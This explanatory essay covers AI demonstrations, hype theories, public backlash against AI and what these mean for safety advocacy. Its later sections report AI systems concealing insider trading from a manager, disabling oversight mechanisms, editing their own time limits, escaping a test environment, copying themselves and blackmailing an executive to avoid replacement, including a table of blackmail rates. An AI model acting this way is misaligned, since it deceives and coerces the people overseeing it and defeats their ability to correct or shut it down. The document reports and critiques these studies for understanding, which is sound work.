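# AI demonstrations, hype and public backlash, and their effect on safety advocacy

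## Demonstrations, hype and safety advocacy: the basic ideas

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unrequested email thanking him for his contributions to computing. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by operating a computer on its own. This one was part of AI Village, a public experiment that the charity Sage runs to show people what such agents can do. Pike responded publicly with a string of obscenities and wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry, according to *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025).

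A demonstration is a staged or published display of what an AI system does, meant to inform, persuade or warn an audience. In *TECH*, a collection edited by Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), the sociologist Claude Rosental also counts street protests and military parades as public demonstrations, and keeps "demo" for the presentation of a technology at work. AI demonstrations are close to his demos, though many are transcripts or test reports that no audience watched live. The best-known is probably the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The collection's editors credit the match with shaping what the public thought neural networks could do.

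Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and draw attention, money or policy to it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, a 2026 paper, quotes the philosopher Adriana Placani, who defines hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", which mostly concerns how people describe existing products. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, looks instead at promises about the future, which make a technology seem inevitable and press investors to act before they miss the chance. Both senses are useful because a company can describe today's product accurately and still oversell the next one. In either sense, a claim can be hype and still turn out to be right.

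Backlash is a hostile public reaction to a technology, its makers or claims about it. Much of the backlash of 2026 had nothing to do with demonstrations of AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes students booing any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies, protests in India, Britain and France, and temporary halts to data-centre construction in places including San Francisco and Thailand. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that data-centre cancellations reached a record in the first quarter of the year amid local resistance. Electricity bills are part of the grievance. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a projection that household rates in Virginia, the centre of the American building boom, will rise by up to 25 percent by 2030.

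Luccioni and LaCroix also noticed that anti-AI protests have varied targets, with posters showing killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. A furious reply to an AI demonstration may therefore be about power bills or jobs, and may reveal little about whether its author believes the demonstration. Pike's complaint was mostly about the industry's harm to the planet and society.

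Safety advocacy, as distinct from safety research, means public efforts to win attention and policy for reducing serious risks from AI, such as AI-assisted attacks or the loss of human control over advanced systems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent and reduce harm from AI systems, and "AI alignment" for the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values even in the worst case. Examples of advocacy in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute's open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which thousands signed, and the activist Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike against the AI company Anthropic.

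### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability demonstration shows that a system can do something difficult or dangerous. Examples include AlphaGo's win and a test in which a model breaks into a simulated company network. A misalignment demonstration shows a system acting against what its makers or users intended, and it requires a different kind of evidence. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work, or it might know the commands but use them only when a researcher tells it to.

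In one experiment they review, a model was given a stock portfolio to manage, a message from a supposed manager worried about the company's results, and an insider tip. When the manager later asked it to explain the trading, the model sometimes concealed its reason, though no one had told it to lie. It had written in its working notes that it could not admit to using inside information. In another experiment, the researchers told models to reach a goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, and some models then disabled an oversight mechanism that stood in the way. This result is harder to interpret, because the models may simply have been following an emphatic order.

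Evidence of what a model can do does not show what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that pressure models to misuse tools, found that ability and tendency were largely separate, and that more capable models were not inherently safer.

One success proves that a system can do something, but no amount of good behaviour proves that it will never do something harmful. Navaie treats this difference as the main reason safety claims need stricter evidence than ordinary claims of progress. Most AI researchers would be delighted with a score of 99.9 percent, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1 percent.

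In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage of safety research by placing models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind). The institute conceded that it might miss a model that sabotages only when highly confident of escaping notice. A related worry is that models behave well because they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such recognition has become more common. However, the models in the institute's study did little better than chance when asked to tell its simulations from real use, so realistic staging seems to help, at least for those models.

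Researchers chose the situation in all these tests. For unplanned events, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has proposed terms. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could lead to such harm. A well-contained test exposes a hazard without causing an incident. An incident proves that harm is possible, but people may argue for months about the cause because nobody controlled the conditions.

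According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public register, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023, and the 2025 count passed that total before the year ended. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, because wider use of AI and more active reporting would both increase the count.

It can also be hard to tell a test from an incident. AI Village was a staged project, but its emails reached people who had never agreed to take part. Taking up a few minutes of a programmer's time hardly fits the OECD's list of harms, but this unplanned part of the experiment was what made the news.

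### Sincerity, accuracy and commercial use

People who argue about AI demonstrations tend to mix up whether the demonstrator is honest, whether the claim is correct, and who makes money from it. A sincere demonstrator believes what the demonstration appears to show and is not trying to mislead anyone. The claim can still be wrong, and a seller can still profit from it.

Sincere people have given demonstrations that were wrong. In the 1960s and 1970s several psychologists taught apes to communicate by signs and came to think they were close to conversing with another species. Washoe, the most famous of the chimpanzees, learned 132 signs within a few years. Herbert Terrace began as a believer and hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. But when he recorded and analysed the training sessions, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs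 without realising it. The owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had similarly cued the animal when to stop tapping its hoof without knowing it. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, tell this story as a warning to people who study "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. They see the same reliance on striking anecdotes and the same shortage of control conditions, along with lurid press coverage of the results. They think the risk is serious enough to deserve better experiments.

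Outside checks are the usual way to correct honest errors, but they appear to be scarce in alignment research. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. The study is very small, with ten papers and one coder, so the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28 percent. Even then, most papers would be unchecked. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, though.

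Another mistake is to conclude too much from a real demonstration. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove a train at a hundred miles an hour into one of its own fuel containers in front of television cameras. Collins and Pinch (2002) recount in *Crash!* that the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. The container's survival was good evidence about that container in that collision, but much weaker evidence about a long fire or a badly sealed lid. The board was also not a neutral party.

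A demonstration can also be honest and accurate but badly run. Willison criticised AI Village's organisers for letting agents email strangers without a human reading the messages first, but did not accuse them of faking anything.

Critics of AI warnings object most strongly to their commercial use. Frightening an audience can sell things. At an investors' summit in Jerusalem in 2020, Rosental found a session called "The High-Tech Horror Show", whose programme promised scary live demos about hacking and fake news, followed by the start-ups that would save everyone. Luccioni and LaCroix make a related charge against the frontier labs. They argue that when a lab announces that a technology could destroy civilisation, it vouches for the technology's power, and so for its market value. A sincere warning could have the same effect, so evidence that its author is sincere does not answer the critics,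 and the warning may still be correct even if a lab profits from it.

### The people involved

Frontier labs' motives attract much suspicion because the labs build the systems, publish many of the demonstrations and sell the products. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, stages misalignment tests, and some of its researchers are among the sharper critics of how others stage them. Non-profit demonstrators such as Sage want people to see AI at work for themselves. Sage's publication AI Digest makes interactive explainers for policymakers and the public and invites readers to draw their own conclusions, whereas campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute advocate particular policies. Critics of the industry such as Luccioni and LaCroix often dislike the labs as much as safety campaigners do, but they regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from harms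 that AI systems already cause.

The general public, technical experts, journalists and lawmakers want different things from the same demonstration. At the Jerusalem summit, Rosental watched journalists use demos to get lively pictures and proof that something had happened, while politicians used them to associate themselves with progress. The Christmas email also drew different responses. Willison, a software developer, reconstructed the agent's actions step by step and criticised the missing human review, while Gizmodo made fun of the whole project.

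People's experience with AI also affects how they see its dangers. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted an ordinary manager, who uses AI for searches and better emails and doesn't understand the alarm, with an Anthropic data scientist, who spends all day with rapidly improving models and finds the danger obvious. Axios wrote that critics tend to hear the labs' warnings as hypocrisy or marketing, yet members of Congress from both parties had just responded to one such warning by calling for new rules. Someone who read only the scornful replies would have missed this. Angry commenters are self-selected, so other evidence is needed to tell whether they represent the wider public.

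The manager's impression is also out of date. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, work in large teams of agents, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", but much of the difference between the two figures is due to progress, and a demonstration from 2025 shows a far weaker system than those now in use.

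### Kinds of evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI abilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early and waiting can both go badly wrong. People who want to know how the public responds to AI demonstrations have a milder version of this problem, because commentary appears within hours but better evidence takes months.

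Theory and argument can explain why a sound warning might fail, or why a company might gain from sounding alarmed, but not how often either happens. Case reports are more concrete, but they have limits too. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky describes the project's results as "existence proofs, not controlled measurements". Tekofsky meant the agents' behaviour, but the phrase applies equally well to the public's. Pike's reply proves that a well-meant demonstration can enrage someone, but we can't tell from it how many other people felt the same.

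Opinion surveys can reach people who never post about AI. But answers shift with the wording of the question, and a person who tells a pollster that AI worries them may never vote or donate because of it. Surveys are also poor at showing what changed anyone's mind. Experiments do this better, because researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and compare their answers afterwards. But the experiments are artificial, since a volunteer who reads one paragraph on a screen is in a very different position from a citizen who has heard two years of argument from all sides.

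Research on warnings that came to nothing relies heavily on studies of other hazards, such as storms. A storm either arrives within days or doesn't, and people in its path can then judge the forecaster. Many warnings about AI have no such date, so the findings may apply only in part. Evidence from actual campaigns is the most relevant to advocates but also the hardest to interpret. A law that passes after a protest might have passed without it, and the people best placed to describe a campaign usually ran it.

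## Theories of how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls

### The Gartner hype cycle

The best-known account of how enthusiasm for a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, a curve that the technology advisory firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003) explain its stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. The curve starts when a breakthrough, press release or public demonstration (the "technology trigger") attracts publicity, usually before anyone has a usable product. Media coverage and start-ups multiply until the technology reaches the "peak of inflated expectations". Then the faults of early products become visible, the press turns hostile, and the technology slides into the "trough of disillusionment", where many suppliers merge or fail. Some customers keep running trials, though, and the surviving suppliers improve their products, which moves the technology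 up the "slope of enlightenment". It reaches the "plateau of productivity" once about 30 percent of its intended users have adopted it, which takes five to eight years for an ordinary technology.

Talk about a technology drives enthusiasm to its peak, and better products and growing adoption drive the later recovery. Linden and Fenn expect most technologies to follow this pattern because people react to anything new in much the same way.

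They also list many exceptions. Instant messaging spread without much publicity and skipped both the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but never find enough users, and others fail when a competitor overtakes them. They called AI a "phoenix", a technology that goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. With so many exceptions, it is hard to imagine a history that would refute the theory.

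The measurements are also partly circular. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, and they place young technologies mainly by how much hype they see, so the resulting chart can't be evidence that hype comes early.

Real technologies have often not followed the curve. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated from decades of Gartner's own placements of technologies on the curve that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Many others caught on without these swings. The estimate is rough, since the placements rest on analysts' impressions. Harro van Lente and colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity in *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), and concluded that patterns of hype vary a lot.

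The hype cycle curve is popular with technology companies. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* points out that the curve is easy to misread as a promise that every technology recovers, which lets a company describe a failed product as one that hasn't reached its plateau yet.

### What promises do

Sociologists of expectations study what people do with a forecast more than whether it is accurate. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe this as looking at the future instead of into it. They draw on van Lente, who treats a technological promise as a kind of unspoken contract. The promise attracts attention and money, and it obliges those who accept it to act. Researchers must deliver, funders must pay, and regulators must prepare. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on this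 approach.

Brown and Michael use the example of transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped that adding human genes to pigs would stop patients' immune systems from rejecting pig organs, and a leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Drug companies invested, partly because transplant patients would need their immune-suppressing drugs, and kidney patients' associations lobbied hard. A government regulator said its committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists because everyone had expected whole organs, not brain cells. Expectations had shaped the committee's membership before there was anything to regulate. Further immune barriers then appeared, many scientists left, and patients moved their hopes to stem cells. Surgeons first transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024.

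A broken promise doesn't necessarily hurt the person who made it. Brown and Michael note that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in share prices and move on to the next field, leaving investors and patients with the loss. Researchers, universities and funders all look better if a grant succeeds, and sometimes nobody records a failure. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, recalls asking research funders how many of their projects had missed their promised breakthroughs and being told "none" or refused an answer.

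People at some distance from the laboratory are often surer of a technology than the people who build it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because doubt is high close to the work, low at a middle distance and high again further out. Researchers know about the failed runs and judgement calls behind a result, while users see only the result. The most distant group includes competitors with a rival technology and critics who object on moral, economic or political grounds. The same scientist can also hold two of these positions, cautious in the laboratory and very confident in front of investors.

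Brown and Michael's interviews fit this reasonably well, though they call their fieldwork a small snapshot. A biotechnologist at the Roslin Institute, which cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into the same barriers as pig organs and blamed the pressure to raise money. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would progress faster because putting a pig kidney into a person was unnatural.

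AI fits MacKenzie's trough less neatly. In the Axios account, the Anthropic data scientist was much surer of AI's dangers than the manager who used it for emails. The trough concerns confidence in a finished result. When a technology changes every few months, insiders may doubt any particular result but still have better reasons than outsiders to expect large changes.

### What a demonstration leaves out

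The sociologist Harry Collins used the 1984 train crash to distinguish demonstrations from experiments. Someone giving a demonstration usually knows how it will end, unlike someone running an experiment, and wants the audience to leave convinced. The electricity board's engineers were already confident that the fuel container would survive, and the crash was for the television audience.

Viewers of the film saw a container survive, but they did not see anyone choose the speed, the angle of impact or the container. Most would not have known which of those choices mattered, though an engineer would have had questions about them. Viewers could feel that they had checked the claim themselves while still relying on the board for nearly everything relevant.

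Wally Smith's *Theatre of Use* (2009) compares demonstrations of information technology to plays. The presenter acts out a scene in which someone uses the product, and the audience doesn't see the rehearsals or failed attempts. In Rosental's account of the Jerusalem summit, the politicians and journalists had little reason to ask about these, since the demo had already given them what they came for.

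Many AI demonstrations begin as experiments. A researcher runs a model hundreds of times without knowing what it will do, and then a single alarming transcript circulates online. Readers don't see the ordinary runs, or how many versions of the instructions the researcher tried first. Publishing the full instructions and how often the behaviour occurred makes a post less interesting, but it gives readers much of the missing information.

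### The Lighthill report

The usual account of AI's first "winter", a period of lost faith and funding, looks like a clear example of promise followed by disappointment. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to perform any human function in an organisation. By the early 1970s researchers had run into the "combinatorial explosion", in which the possibilities a program must search multiply so fast as a problem grows that a more powerful computer hardly helps.

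Britain's Science Research Council then asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to review it. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) gave a lay person's view after two months of reading. Lighthill approved of factory automation and of computer studies of the brain, but dismissed the ambitious work meant to join them into a general science of machine intelligence. He highly praised one demonstration, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which followed typed English instructions to move blocks around in a simulated scene. But he added that one swallow does not make a summer, and he did not change his mind about the broader work.

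Historians have found that events were messier than the usual story, in which the Lighthill report destroyed British support for AI and made American funders more sceptical. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows from archives that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on his supposedly independent report. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose, because legislators in the Vietnam years were concerned about the military's power over universities.

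Haigh also doubts that the field shrank at all. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership is a poor measure of research money, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered. But it is strange to call this a general winter when the group's membership nearly tripled. In a later article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s, after the collapse of a government-funded bubble in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists.

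The sociology of expectations still explains part of why early AI lost funding. The field had few commercial products, so its laboratories depended on persuading a handful of sponsors that success was close, and they had little to fall back on when someone influential stopped believing them. Lighthill's complaint about disappointed hopes was also fair. But disappointment alone doesn't explain who lost funding or when, which also depended on the Vietnam War and a dispute about a laboratory in Edinburgh.

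### How ChatGPT became a sensation

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it gained 100 million users in two months. In *Ask Me Anything!*, Bareis reconstructs how the excitement grew, using the websites of leading chatbots, public statements by well-known technology figures, and New York Times articles published up to August 2024.

Bareis finds four recurring elements. Companies and commentators presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the underlying language models learn by predicting text. They treated the chatbots' uncanny and manipulative side as entertainment. They turned the competition between technology giants into a spectacle. They also described the future as either apocalypse or salvation, which is the element most relevant to people who warn about AI risk. In Bareis's view, executives could not have done this alone. Journalists and ordinary users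 spread the story, and Bareis calls the audience a "complicit collaborator".

The study is more persuasive about how the story spread than about the motives behind it. Bareis describes the people who drive hype as opportunists who don't care whether what they say is true. Yet the list of prominent figures includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists known for warning about AI, alongside the heads of Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Appearing often in the news with an alarming message is weak evidence that someone doesn't care about the truth. The texts also can't show how readers interpreted them.

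ChatGPT's launch also fits Gartner's curve badly. Linden and Fenn put the peak of hype at a time when almost nobody has adopted the technology and products are poor, though they allow for rare exceptions they call "fast runners". Millions of people had tried ChatGPT within weeks. Each of them could run a private demonstration with their own questions, which no viewer of the train crash could do. But the chatbot's fluency hid its errors, because false answers read as smoothly as true ones.

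### Researchers as a source of hype

Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that much AI hype starts in research itself, not with salespeople or reporters. Thais counts as hype any claim about an AI system that lacks support from sound experiments or rigorous theory, so an honest researcher can produce it by accident.

Test results can lead people to expect too much of a technology. A medical AI system may do well on images from one hospital and fail on images from another. A test may also measure something narrower than its name suggests. Researchers found that BERT, an early language model, had done well on a test of argument comprehension by picking up statistical cues in the wording. A paper that reports the high score is accurate, but the claim that the model understands arguments goes well beyond that result.

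Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and this money encourages exaggeration. Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which people get quick returns by exaggerating how new their work is and playing down its problems. Occasionally this leads to cheating, as when the Chinese company Baidu broke the rules of a well-known image-recognition test and advertised the result.

Word choice also contributes to hype. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* coins the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its ordinary meaning. Its examples include a well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. That paper's title uses the phrase "elicits reasoning", but its text leaves open whether the model is really reasoning. A researcher who meets an objection can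 retreat to the technical sense. The same habit can affect warnings about AI, since "deception" and "scheming" also have both technical and everyday meanings.

In 2024 Thais classed claims that language models were capable of general reasoning as unsupported, which makes them hype under Thais's definition. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so dismissing those claims would have led people to underestimate later progress.

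### Whether the cycle fits 2025 and 2026

Commentators began announcing the downturn early. In September 2024, Hiltzik (2024) wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* that companies were finding AI's usefulness elusive and that chatbots still made things up. By August 2025, Gartner had placed generative AI, which produces text and images, in the trough of disillusionment. BigDATAwire (2025) linked this to stalled projects and reported that only 43 percent of organisations considered their data ready for AI.

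This is at least plausible for corporate buyers. A model can improve greatly without making money for a company whose records are disorganised. Gartner (2026) reported in October that worries about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves, though investment remained strong. It found that 17 percent of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60 percent expected to within two years. It also predicted that companies would cancel over 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

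The public backlash fits this pattern much less well. A trough is supposed to follow when a technology fails to do what its promoters promised, and to end when products improve. Between 2025 and 2026 AI systems became far more capable, but public hostility grew. Some of the hostility does come from disappointment, since people who complain about "slop" are complaining about quality. But the protesters with posters of killer robots and the residents fighting data centres were not saying that AI doesn't work.

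Gartner's curve plots a technology's visibility, which is a poor measure of this kind of feeling because a technology can be highly visible and widely disliked. The sociology of expectations is more useful here because it allows for the same promise meaning different things to different people. When an AI company says that its systems will soon do most office work, an investor expects a profit, while an office worker may expect to be laid off. If the worker believes the company, each new demonstration of progress is more cause for worry. Anger would then rise with capability even if the company broke no promises, though this is still only a hypothesis.

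The two explanations lead to different advice. A company that sees public anger as a trough in enthusiasm will expect better models to calm it, but people may be angry because the models are getting better. People who warn about AI risk could make a similar mistake. Showing what a system can do may help persuade someone who thinks AI is useless, but someone who fears losing a job to AI already believes it works.

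## Why a sound demonstration may change no minds: the arguments

### Byrnes's argument

Experts can be hard to persuade too, because they can usually explain what a demonstration shows them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in December 2024. When an AI system does something alarming in a demonstration, a knowledgeable optimist can look at the code, the training data and the instructions, and work out why. The behaviour then seems unsurprising, and it hurt nobody, so the optimist sees no reason to change their mind.

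A program's behavior can nearly always be explained, because its code and inputs determine what it does. After AI agents carried out an attack in July 2026, OpenAI published some disturbing lines from the agents' written reasoning. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport explained these lines as ordinary language-model output.

Being able to explain a behaviour after seeing it is a weak reason to call it unsurprising. Byrnes warns that behaviour can feel obvious in hindsight to people who would never have predicted it. He also thinks it proves nothing that a system is "just" following an algorithm, since the same is true of human brains and would be true of an invading alien army.

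Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, makes the mistake easier to see. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a model was equally likely to misbehave in a test whether its safety training was reliable or unreliable, this ratio is one and the expert is right not to change their mind. If misbehaviour was five times as likely under unreliable training, the odds that the training is unreliable should rise fivefold, however well anyone can explain the mechanism. The correct revision depends on what the expert expected before the test, and few people write that down.

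Byrnes replies to the unimpressed expert that the demonstration was meant for someone else. People dismiss the danger for different reasons. Some are wrong about how algorithms behave, others are wrong about how people or institutions will behave, and many haven't thought it through. An expert who learned nothing from the demonstration probably disagrees with Byrnes about people or institutions, which a demonstration of an algorithm doesn't address. The same demonstration may surprise someone who thought no AI would ever do such a thing. Byrnes recommends quoting real people who have made the claim that the demonstration refutes, which at least guards against refuting a view that nobody holds.

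One of several readers who objected to Byrnes's argument thought the problem was that demonstrations were too weak. In this reader's analogy, a person who laughs at the idea that a small lump of metal could hurt them from across a field will stop laughing when it shoots an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that strong demonstrations would move some people, but not those who believe that nobody would be stupid enough to run a dangerous system, a belief he thought only real deaths would refute. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about how many decision-makers a demonstration could win over, and at what cost.

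Another reader said that no number of cases of an AI pursuing a goal it was given would worry him. But he named results that would change his mind, such as a text-predicting model turning into a single-minded maximiser of some goal. His complaint is fair for some experiments.

Another objection concerned incentives. If people can gain political power by warning of dangers they can't demonstrate, they can gain it with false warnings as easily as with true ones. Byrnes answered that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and John von Neumann worried about AI for sound reasons, long before anyone could demonstrate the danger. That may be so, but most voters and politicians can't check such reasoning. They can learn something from a demonstration, even if it persuades fewer people than its makers hope.

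### Three kinds of sceptic

The same discussion produced a useful way to group sceptics. Capability sceptics think that AI able to match people at everything is centuries away. Misalignment sceptics expect a truly intelligent system to reflect on life and conclude that it should be kind. Takeover sceptics expect people to stay in control, either because even a brilliant AI couldn't escape confinement or because AI will improve slowly enough for people to keep up.

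A capability demonstration can persuade only people who doubt AI's capabilities. ChatGPT seems to have changed many of their minds, and by late 2026, when AI was proving famous theorems, little of their position was still defensible. Someone sceptical of AI takeover can accept all those proofs and reasonably answer that proving theorems is different from seizing power.

Misalignment demonstrations are meant for people who expect AI to be kind. Some of them will say that the misbehaving model was too stupid to see its error, though that explanation becomes less plausible as more capable models misbehave. They will be right to ignore a demonstration like ChaosGPT, because the creator of that 2023 program told it to destroy humanity.

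Nobody can safely demonstrate an AI takeover. Researchers can test parts of one, such as breaking into a network or evading a monitor, but a sceptic can accept that an AI could do each part and still believe that people would notice in time. Advocates who show this sceptic an AI committing blackmail may have good evidence but fail to persuade them, because it doesn't address whether people would notice.

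### When alarming behaviour becomes ordinary

*Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses two cases that sounded frightening only at first. The Japanese start-up Sakana had built an "AI scientist" that wrote mostly bad computer science papers. When it ran out of time on a task, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. But the program worked by showing each error message to a language model and asking for a fix, and removing the limit is an obvious fix for a time-out.

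In a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, nicknamed "Strawberry", OpenAI's staff accidentally made the target file unreachable. The model found a badly configured part of the surrounding computer and used it to start a new test environment that contained the file. OpenAI called this benign but said it had elements of power-seeking. Alexander thought the company had told a hacking AI to hack and forgotten to exclude its own computers.

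Alexander writes that in 2010 people would have considered an AI plainly dangerous if it lied to users, edited its own code or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these things, but each case had a boring explanation. People had likewise said that holding a conversation or winning at chess would prove that a machine could think, then dropped each test once a machine passed it. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He doesn't think such dismissals are always a mistake, since it would have been silly to decide in the 1960s that the simple chatbot ELIZA had solved intelligence.

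Alexander's prediction has proved about half right. Specialists who read the transcripts still explain alarming behaviour away, but plenty of other people have found it scary. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London about a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) likened the talk to telling ghost stories by flashlight. Hinton's conclusion goes further than the behaviour supports, because a model playing a part or following an instruction might also copy itself. But the talk was meant to frighten people with something a real AI had done, and members of Congress took a lab's warning seriously in September 2026.

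In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that a developer would slow down or stop using its own AI if it caught the system really trying to escape. Colleagues could dismiss the attempt as one strange event among millions of runs, or as a model imitating science fiction, and competitors would still be racing ahead. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* raises the same concern. If a model puts a security flaw in the code that monitors it, it may have been confused or meant to undermine its overseers, and while nobody knows which, "the default will be to under-react".

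The closest thing to a test of this in 2025 was a simulation in which, Anthropic reported, its new model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown. Anthropic released the model anyway, then changed how it trained later models. This is a more serious response than Shlegeris feared, but it is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a real escape, because nothing had gone wrong outside the simulation.

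### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* gives the full results for 16 models from several companies. Each model played Alex, an agent that handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval. From the emails, Alex learned that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to replace it that day and that Johnson was having an affair. The researchers never told any model to blackmail anyone, but in the main version they told the model to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system had a more global outlook.

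In a second version, the researchers removed the assigned goal and stated that the replacement had exactly the same priorities, so only the threat of replacement remained. They ran each version 100 times per model.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
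| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Johnson when it had no assigned goal, but Claude Opus 4 often did. With neither a goal conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone, so the affair alone wasn't enough to cause blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent, which is a large reduction, but the model still often disobeyed the instruction.

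The researchers also instructed Claude Opus 4 to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it recognised that nothing was at stake. However, Anthropic acknowledged that what a model writes about its situation may not match what drives its behaviour.

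### The charge that the scenario was contrived

The blackmail scenario was deliberately contrived. Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting it to make two of their own models misbehave more often. They closed off the ethical options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. They also conceded that presenting the affair and the shutdown together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, prompting the models to use the information simply because it was there. They knew of no such blackmail in real-world use.

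Summerfield and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute researchers who compared such work with the ape-language studies, argued that a result obtained this way is weak evidence of how often a model would behave like this in ordinary use. They compared the model to an actor, whose willingness to jail dissidents on stage is no evidence of how they behave at home. They also suspected that the results seemed alarming largely because of the menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Some shutdown experiments create formally the same conflict by ordering a model both to finish its task and to switch itself off.

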